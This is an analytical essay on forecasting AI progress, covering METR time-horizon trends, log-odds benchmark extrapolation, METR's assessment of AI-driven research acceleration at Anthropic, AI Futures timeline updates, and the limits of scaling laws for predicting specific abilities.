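All three doubling times come from METR's data. METR estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to early 2025. The pace may have quickened to a doubling every four months from 2024. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks and dropping flawed ones, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. Doubling every 89 days would mean about seventeenfold growth a year.

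The error also grows with the length of the forecast. If the true doubling time is 4.4 months and a forecaster uses 4, the forecast is 1.2 times the true value after one year and 2.6 times the true value after five.

Forecasts of when the horizon will reach a given length vary much less across the table's rows than forecasts of its length in a given year. The rows differ several thousandfold on the horizon in 2031, so a forecaster who is unsure which row is right can say almost nothing useful about it. But in all three rows, a fiftyfold increase, from a 40-hour week to about a year of full-time work, would come between spring 2028 and spring 2030, provided that growth stays exponential.

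### Percentages and log-odds

A test score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. If a model's capability rises steadily, its score p on a typical benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, and the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), rise in a straight line. Call the yearly rise r. The score itself then changes at the rate

dp/dt = r · p · (1 − p).

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the score grows in proportion to itself, and steady progress doubles it repeatedly, from 2% to 4% to 8%. Near 100%, steady progress repeatedly halves the share of failures. The score gains percentage points fastest between these extremes. A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, which Todd had missed.

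The mistake makes a large difference to the forecast. If the best score on a benchmark has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months, extending the line in percentage points gives 13% after another 27 months. Extending it in log-odds gives 50% by then, and 90% after 45 months.

A forecaster using log-odds still has to judge where to start the trend line. On the main set of FrontierMath problems, the best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025. A log-odds line drawn to that score from the 18.7% that OpenAI's o3 model achieved a year earlier would have predicted about 61% for September 2026. A line drawn from the 2% record that stood just before o3 would have predicted nearly 90%. The actual score was 94%. Both lines use the right scale and the same 2025 score, and they differ only in whether they include the jump to o3.

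Low scores are also the hardest to measure. On a test with 100 problems, 2% means two correct answers, and the statistical error in the log-odds is about 0.7, as large as the whole step from 2% to 4%. Ho and colleagues note that their combined scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most of the available scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. They also note that a benchmark's real floor and ceiling can differ from 0% and 100%. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and faulty problems can keep a perfect model below 100%. A forecaster who ignores either effect will misread progress near that end of the range.

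### Why early data can't separate an exponential from an S-curve

Everyone knows the ceiling of a test score. Nobody knows whether the time horizon has one, or where. If it does, a natural formula is the logistic curve

H(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint and k sets the speed. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to L·e^(−km)·e^(kt), a pure exponential. L and m now appear only in the combination L·e^(−km). A high ceiling reached late and a low ceiling reached soon produce the same early data, so no statistical method can tell them apart.

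The logistic and exponential curves separate slowly at first. When the logistic curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential. If the horizon has been doubling every four months, it reaches that point about 13 months before the midpoint. METR's estimate of any single model's horizon is far less precise than 10%, so an analyst could be a year from the midpoint and see no sign of a slowdown.

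Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the midpoint, where growth starts to slow, might already have passed. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

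That comparison is less impressive than it looks, and the paper acknowledges that it isn't fair. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, so their fit depends mostly on the newest models, which can do tasks lasting hours, and very little on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds.

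Their second model has more of a story behind it. It treats capability as a product of two parts, the base model and the reasoning that developers added from late 2024, each with its own S-curve:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

In the fit, the base part reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its midpoint in June 2026. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this view, the long exponential comes from a series of separate inventions, each taking over as the gains from the previous one run out, and it continues only as long as new inventions arrive.

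Results since February allow a test of both models. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. The simple curve reached its midpoint before GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14 hours, so the simple curve's ceiling proved too low almost as soon as the curve appeared.

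The two-part model holds up longer because its projections match METR's until about July 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5's level, it reaches about 7 hours by then. Both parts would be past their midpoints, so the horizon could at most quadruple from there, to about 27 hours, and would probably stop nearer 14. Press accounts now put the newest models' horizon at about a working week. METR has since changed its tasks, so the levels aren't perfectly comparable, but there is no sign of the predicted plateau.

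Ge and colleagues said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their general point, that the data before 2026 could not rule out a levelling-off, still holds. But the idea is hard to refute, because if progress continues, a defender can always say that another invention arrived. It becomes useful only when someone names the next invention in advance and estimates how far it can take progress.

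### The faster trend since 2024

A trend can also get steeper. Ho and colleagues ran a program that searches for a change of slope in their combined capability scale, and it found one in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as much.

The same researchers tested their program for detecting such breaks on simulated data. It usually detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months if noise was moderate and every developer sped up. But when the data contained no speed-up, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a real doubling a one-in-five chance, and the program catches 90% of real ones. After an alarm, the chance rises to only 37%. The 2024 break fell just short of the program's threshold for an alarm, so the case for it depends on its agreement with other evidence.

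Epoch AI looked at four measures and found strong evidence that three of them had sped up: the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well. The three measures are not independent, since their data come from the same models.

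In early 2025, forecasters could expect the old slope to return, the new one to continue, or something in between. Todd often picked a number halfway between the two, and progress then stayed on the faster line. His caution was reasonable at the time, but over a long forecast it would have led to a large error whichever slope turned out to be right. Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to time horizon implies that time horizons grow by a factor of 3.7 a year on the old slope and 12.7 on the new one. After five years, the two projections differ by a factor of about 500, so a forecast halfway between them on the capability scale would be off by a factor of about 22 either way.

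If a forecaster thinks the two slopes are equally likely, their forecast should have two peaks, with little probability between them. A forecaster who gives only the midpoint hides this split and predicts an outcome that neither slope would produce. But real trends can drift to an intermediate slope, in which case the midpoint is more accurate.

There was also an argument for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Suppose a company's total computing grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it. If the company raises that share to 50% over two years, its computing for reinforcement learning grows 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so this growth has to fall back towards fourfold. The argument is good because it gives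 a cause and a rough date, but it doesn't account for other causes that might push the slope up at the same time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important possible cause of a change in slope is AI itself. If models do a growing share of the work of building better models, progress could speed up further progress and make the trend steeper. A forecaster would want to know how much of this work models already do, but most of the evidence is inside companies.

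METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest look so far by an outside group. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 staff interviews and studied internal records of benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

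METR's central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and includes scores for unreleased Anthropic models. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the AECI has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

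The confidence interval covers only statistical error within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable methods. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower number. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

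METR guesses AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. It is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps human researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for the 80% guess are among the missing parts. Even the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreement within METR's team.

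Anthropic's public position has been more cautious. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and warned that this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording is consistent with these figures but gives a very different impression.

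Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and on 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Until it does, outsiders can partly examine the 1.9 figure but have to take the share due to AI on trust.

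### Other explanations for the speed-up

In spring 2026, when the evidence came mainly from one model, Mythos Preview, Todd considered four explanations for its high scores. First, Anthropic might have been lucky or catching up. Second, it might have used far more computing power on this model than usual, as suggested by Mythos costing about five times as much to use. Third, models might have learned general skills that make long tasks suddenly easier. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd favoured the first two explanations and suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases also scored above the trend.

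Anthropic's later internal models scored well, which makes pure luck less likely. METR's finding on training compute counts against the second explanation, at least as a lasting cause. It doesn't rule out other extra spending, such as on experiments, staff or purchased training tasks. That spending would also raise the slope, but a company can't keep increasing it faster than its income and investors allow.

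A single large jump can also look like a steeper slope. Suppose a score rises by 15 points a year throughout, but one new model adds an extra 5 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to that year's data has a slope of 22.5 points a year, 1.5 times the true slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. He accepts that METR's data rule out a jump with no change in slope. But several of the unreleased models seem to be different versions of released ones, so the chart has fewer independent points than it appears to.

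Over five years, a rise in the slope from 15 to 29 points a year adds 70 points to the forecast for 2031, far more than a one-time jump of 5 points. METR's line shows roughly that rise in slope.

A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page opened in 2024, offers a more specific alternative. It attributes the 2024 ECI speed-up to OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's models showed no change in 2024, but their rate of improvement also roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data. On this reading, each company's pace doubled once, at different times, and the pace of the industry's best score did not double twice. Anthropic may have started large-scale training of reasoning models later.

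This explains why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes everyone, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered at the start. It is harder to reconcile with the redacted evidence, which convinced METR that AI is the main cause today. Outsiders, including nostalgebraist, can't examine that evidence.

If delayed reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's new slope, that slope should stay about constant, and OpenAI should see no second break. If AI-assisted research explains it, OpenAI should also see a second break, since its staff use agents heavily too, and both companies' slopes should keep rising. The best public ECI score had shown no second break by September 2026. This supports the reinforcement learning explanation, but not strongly, because the public index leaves out unreleased models. thezvi notes that adding the internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from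 about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

AI would have to make individual researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each supplies half of it and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods supply two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In the simplest economic model, where the two are equally important, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. For methods to improve two to three times as fast without extra compute for experiments, researchers' effective work has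 to rise four- to ninefold.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. After correcting for this, Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. She describes this as each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, which is worth much more than a team ten times as large.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of its best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the figure comes from interviews and informal polls in the company's chat system, and Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. When Anthropic staff reported a fourfold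 gain from Mythos Preview in the spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true gain at about 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

Records of finished work are harder to inflate than opinions, although they have problems too. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

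Cotra's tenfold estimate also depends on where in METR's range the true speed-up lies. At the low end, progress is 1.3 times as fast, and if AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, its contribution alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. If methods supply half of progress, they have to improve about 1.5 times as fast, which requires researchers to be only about 2.2 times as productive, before the correction for used-up ideas. Kwa's result is compatible with both this gain and a tenfold one, so the productivity evidence doesn't show which end of METR's range is right, unless one believes the staff's own estimates.

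### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A lasting doubling of speed would change a five-year forecast a great deal, but a speed-up that keeps growing would change it far more. Better AI makes research more productive, but each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. In "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" (July 2026), a METR note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

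A small change in how fast research productivity rises relative to the difficulty of new ideas can turn a gradual slowdown into explosive growth. Suppose better methods double a model's effective capability in six months, and nothing else changes. If the next doubling raises research productivity slightly less than it raises the difficulty of new ideas, each doubling might take 15% longer than the one before. Five years would then contain between six and seven doublings, compared with ten at a constant pace. If productivity instead rises more than difficulty by the same margin, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in just under four years. Some bottleneck would limit progress long before then, and the formula would no longer apply.

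METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in ideas, computing or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view changed several times as it learned more. The finding also covers only one of the five years in the forecast. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI does not speed up come to take most of the total time, and they may not be visible as bottlenecks until the other steps have become fast.

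### AI Futures moves its dates forward

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reacted within a week with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which translates METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's own model had failed to predict this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

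They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. By this they roughly mean AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

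Several calculations support the new dates.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own productivity estimates | Mid-2028 |
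| Keep only the runs of the group's old model that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall close together, but the methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data. If the company's benchmarks overstate its progress or its staff overrate AI's help, several of the dates are too early. The February 2027 date may also be too early because it comes from only the runs that match the new figure. The model gave those runs a very low probability, and they tend to have extreme assumptions that also make everything afterwards go fast. When the group additionally required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

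Someone who trusted the old model could instead doubt the measurement. Suppose that, before METR's result, the chance of a true speed-up of 1.7 or more was 4%, and that METR would report something like its actual result in 80% of such cases. If METR would also report it in 10% of cases where the true speed-up was lower, the chance rises only to 25%. If that error rate is 2%, the chance rises to about 63%. So the disagreement depends on how often a careful team with inside access, working on a noisy index, would see a doubling that wasn't there. METR said that 1.3 would not surprise it, which suggests that the error rate is not tiny. But the old model also missed by a wide margin in under three months, though that may have been bad luck.

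Naam raises a different objection, that the tasks agents can reliably do inside OpenAI have lengthened far more slowly since June than these forecasts imply. The AI Futures dates hold only if development continues at full speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down. If companies or governments slow development and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, that will not show whether the forecast was right.

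## Why scaling laws do not say which abilities will arrive

The trends discussed so far plot capability against time. A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data and training compute. Scaling laws have a good record, and developers rely on them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. But they predict only the error, and forecasters usually want to know what a model with that error can do.

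### What the formula predicts

The usual measure of error is the loss, which some developers call log-perplexity. The loss on each token, or fragment of text, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it based on everything before it. The model's loss is the average over a large text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a 25% probability after the first three words, its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69.

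In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted the formula that most researchers still start from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A and B determine how much loss a limited model size and limited data add, and the exponents α and β determine how fast those additions shrink as N and D grow.

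Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart. They estimated E at 1.817, A at 482, α at 0.348, B at 2,085 and β at 0.366. Hoffmann's group had used its findings to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, which is 0.157 above the floor, E. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need about 100 times the computing and would have a loss of 1.886, which is 0.069 above the floor.

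*Skaling* (2026) tested the formula on several collections of training runs. The formula accounted for 95% to 99.8% of the variation in loss, but its errors were three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

The floor is harder to estimate. Hoffmann's group put it at 1.693, mainly because its fitting program stopped too early. With the group's values, the larger model above would reach a loss of 1.806, which is below the floor Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. Because of the same mistake, the fit gave an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although two other methods in Hoffmann's paper gave about 20. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts the search from a grid of initial values (4,500 in the original version) and keeps the best result. This protects against a bad starting point, but not against every search stopping too early.

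### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast from a scaling law. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its computing, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the computing used, b is negative and c is the floor. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results from that run. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell on the predicted curve. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor the amount of computing.

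OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, using models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

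The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because a success rate of zero gives no trend to extrapolate. It therefore excludes the problems that small models never solve, which most interest a forecaster looking for new abilities.

The trend was misleading on another task, Hindsight Neglect, in which models must judge whether a bet was worth taking by its odds, not its outcome. Someone who risks $100 for a small chance of winning $5 has made a bad bet even if they win. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores started near the level expected from guessing and fell below it at around 10^22 training calculations. Researchers call this inverse scaling. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so anyone who had extended the trend would have wrongly predicted even lower scores.

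Ordinary exams show how unevenly abilities can change between two models.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leetcode programming problems, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| Leetcode programming problems, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| AP Calculus BC (grades 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Language (grades 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 12, a school mathematics contest | 30 of 150 | 60 of 150 |
| AMC 10, the version for younger pupils | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |

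The drop on AMC 10 amounts to one question, so it may be chance. But no one could have inferred from a perfect forecast of GPT-4's loss that its calculus result would improve by three grades while its English result stayed the same.

### Fifty steps in a row

Loss is an average over all the text in the test, and a particular ability may matter for very little of that text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. That change would be too small to notice beside the 0.088 drop that a hundredfold increase in computing produced in the example above.

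The success rate on a task with many steps can also rise much faster than the accuracy per step. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and errors at different steps are independent. With 90% accuracy per step, the chance of completing the task is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With 99% accuracy, it is about 60%. The table shows what happens if each new model halves the error rate per step.

| Errors per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
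|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 73% |

Performance on the steps improves steadily, but someone who counts only completed tasks would see almost no successes and then a rapid rise. If tested on 100 such tasks, the first model would fail all of them about 60% of the time.

Taking the logarithm of the success rate removes most of this effect. For small error rates, −ln(success) is about 50 times the error rate per step, so if the error rate falls smoothly, so does −ln(success). OpenAI's HumanEval formula also uses the logarithm, and assumes that the average of −ln(pass rate) is proportional to C^(−k), where k is a positive constant.

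Real tasks often allow second attempts. If a model with 90% accuracy per step notices every failed step and retries it once, it gets 99% of steps right. Its chance of finishing a 50-step task then rises from 0.5% to about 60%, even though it is no more accurate on any single attempt. Developers can teach this kind of checking after pretraining, for example with reinforcement learning, and a scaling law fitted to pretraining loss doesn't account for it.

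### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected many examples in which scores stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. Researchers had often scored answers as either entirely right or wrong. Scores on sums with several digits jump when only perfect answers count, but rise gradually when nearly correct answers get partial credit. Schaeffer's group also used harsher scoring to create apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any.

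GPT-4's result on the US bar exam shows how much the choice of metric can affect how large an improvement looks. GPT-4 scored 298 points out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213, a rise from 53% to 75% of the available points. The same rise took it from around the 10th percentile of human candidates to around the 90th, because most candidates score between those two scores.

Schaeffer's argument convincingly explains many reported jumps. It helps forecasters less, because in practice a result is often useful only if all of it is correct. A program with one faulty line may be useless, and a customer needs every digit of a total to be right. In the 50-step example, the jump in completed tasks is real for anyone who needs the task done.

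A forecaster could have predicted that jump by measuring accuracy on single steps. But someone would have to think of the task beforehand, divide it into the right steps and test small models on each. The forecast of per-step accuracy also has to be very precise, because 98% accuracy per step gives a 36% chance of completing the task, while 99% gives about 60%.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the later research and concludes that better metrics reduce the irregularity in task scores but don't remove it.

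### Why single tasks resist prediction

Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to forecast, even though the questions have few steps and a fixed set of answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), also by Schaeffer's group, traces the difficulty to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the likeliest wrong option 4%, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. The model is marked correct. A larger model gives the right answer 10% and the same wrong option 12%, so it is marked wrong, although its loss on the right answer is lower (2.3 instead of 3.0). To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probability of each wrong option will change.

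*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) tested how common such failures are, using models and data from two earlier projects. As few as 39% of tasks improved predictably. On the others, scores rose and then fell, showed no trend, or jumped. Changing the training text, or the text used to measure the loss, could change which tasks were predictable. The two projects may share biases, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, saying better ones might work.

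Some newer results look more encouraging. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes trained on different data, and averaged each model's accuracy over five language tests. Plotted against loss, these averages fell on a single curve, so loss alone was enough to predict them.

These findings are compatible, because averaging cancels out much of the irregularity in single tasks. If eight tasks each deviate from their trend by about 10 percentage points, independently of one another, their average deviates by only about 3.5. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which tested models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, found that accuracy on single tasks varied considerably from one saved version of a model to the next, particularly in small models, while averages were steadier. Forecasters can therefore be more confident that models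 will improve at a broad group of tasks than that they will master any one of them.

The encouraging study also couldn't use accuracy on its hardest tests, because small models score close to zero on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming problems). The researchers instead measured how much probability each model gave to the text of the correct answer. That probability rises smoothly long before a model can produce the answer itself, but the rise doesn't show when the model will start producing it.

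Loss predicts scores well only under restrictive conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design, if they are trained on the same data. But developers change their data with almost every model. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that larger chemistry models trained on more data had lower loss, but their scores on practical tasks varied widely.

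Training after pretraining further weakens the connection between compute and accuracy. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that simple laws relating the two often hold in controlled experiments, but that later training can substantially shift a model's scores without any change to its pretraining.

### Methods that try to do better

Researchers can forecast performance on a task in two steps. They first predict a model's loss on the correct answers, then predict accuracy from that loss. The first step is usually more reliable, but the second requires some models that already do better than guessing.

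Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed "observational scaling laws", which use the published benchmark scores of existing models instead of training new ones. The method condenses these scores into a few general measures of capability, relates those measures to the computing used in training, and uses them to predict performance on harder tasks. It draws on many more models than one company would train for an experiment, but the models differ in data and training method, which adds noise.

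Ho and colleagues' capability scale is similar but leaves out computing power, and its errors suggest how precise such methods can be. On average, it accounts for 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, those figures correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 9 points. The scale was fitted to these same scores, so its errors on a new model or benchmark will probably be larger.

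Ho and colleagues also converted capability C into METR's time horizon, using the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

They fitted it to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5, with C = 2.65, it predicts a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. An error of 0.1 in C, about two months of progress on their trend, changes the predicted horizon by 45%.

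Most single benchmarks did worse than the combined scale. Among the 18 with enough data, the median accounted for 62% of the variation. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model, even though the benchmark overlaps with METR's software tasks. The combined scale is therefore useful for forecasting how long a task models can complete, but not which tasks of that length they will fail.

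Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when models would gain an ability. They gave small models extra training on the task itself, known as fine-tuning, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual. By varying the amount of fine-tuning, they estimated how capable a model must be to do the task without it. In some cases, this correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much computing would have the ability. If developers increase computing fourfold each year, the method gives about a year's warning, and only for tasks someone has already chosen to test.

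*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most of these methods need either a family of similar models of different sizes or reasonable scores from many existing models. A forecaster looking five years ahead has neither for a design that doesn't exist yet or a task on which every current model scores zero.

### OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes loss as a common measure of progress that developers could use to set shared limits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed sample of company code that was kept out of training.

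| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The third column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities. By this measure, the original ChatGPT predicts only slightly worse than a model that can do research mathematics.

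The clearest result for forecasters is that pretraining still produces gains, as Raschka points out. Losses fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

The series is a much weaker guide to abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over much of that period, scores on Ho and colleagues' scale rose from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5, almost two years of progress at their trend rate. Those gains came mainly from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, scored 2.09, slightly below the much cheaper o1-mini. Someone in 2023 with a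 perfect forecast of the loss of OpenAI's models up to late 2025 would have expected very little progress. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its loss.

Part of the flat stretch may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. After GPT-4, the company changed how it divides text into tokens, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, because each token would contain more to predict. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but says OpenAI admits the test text is small.

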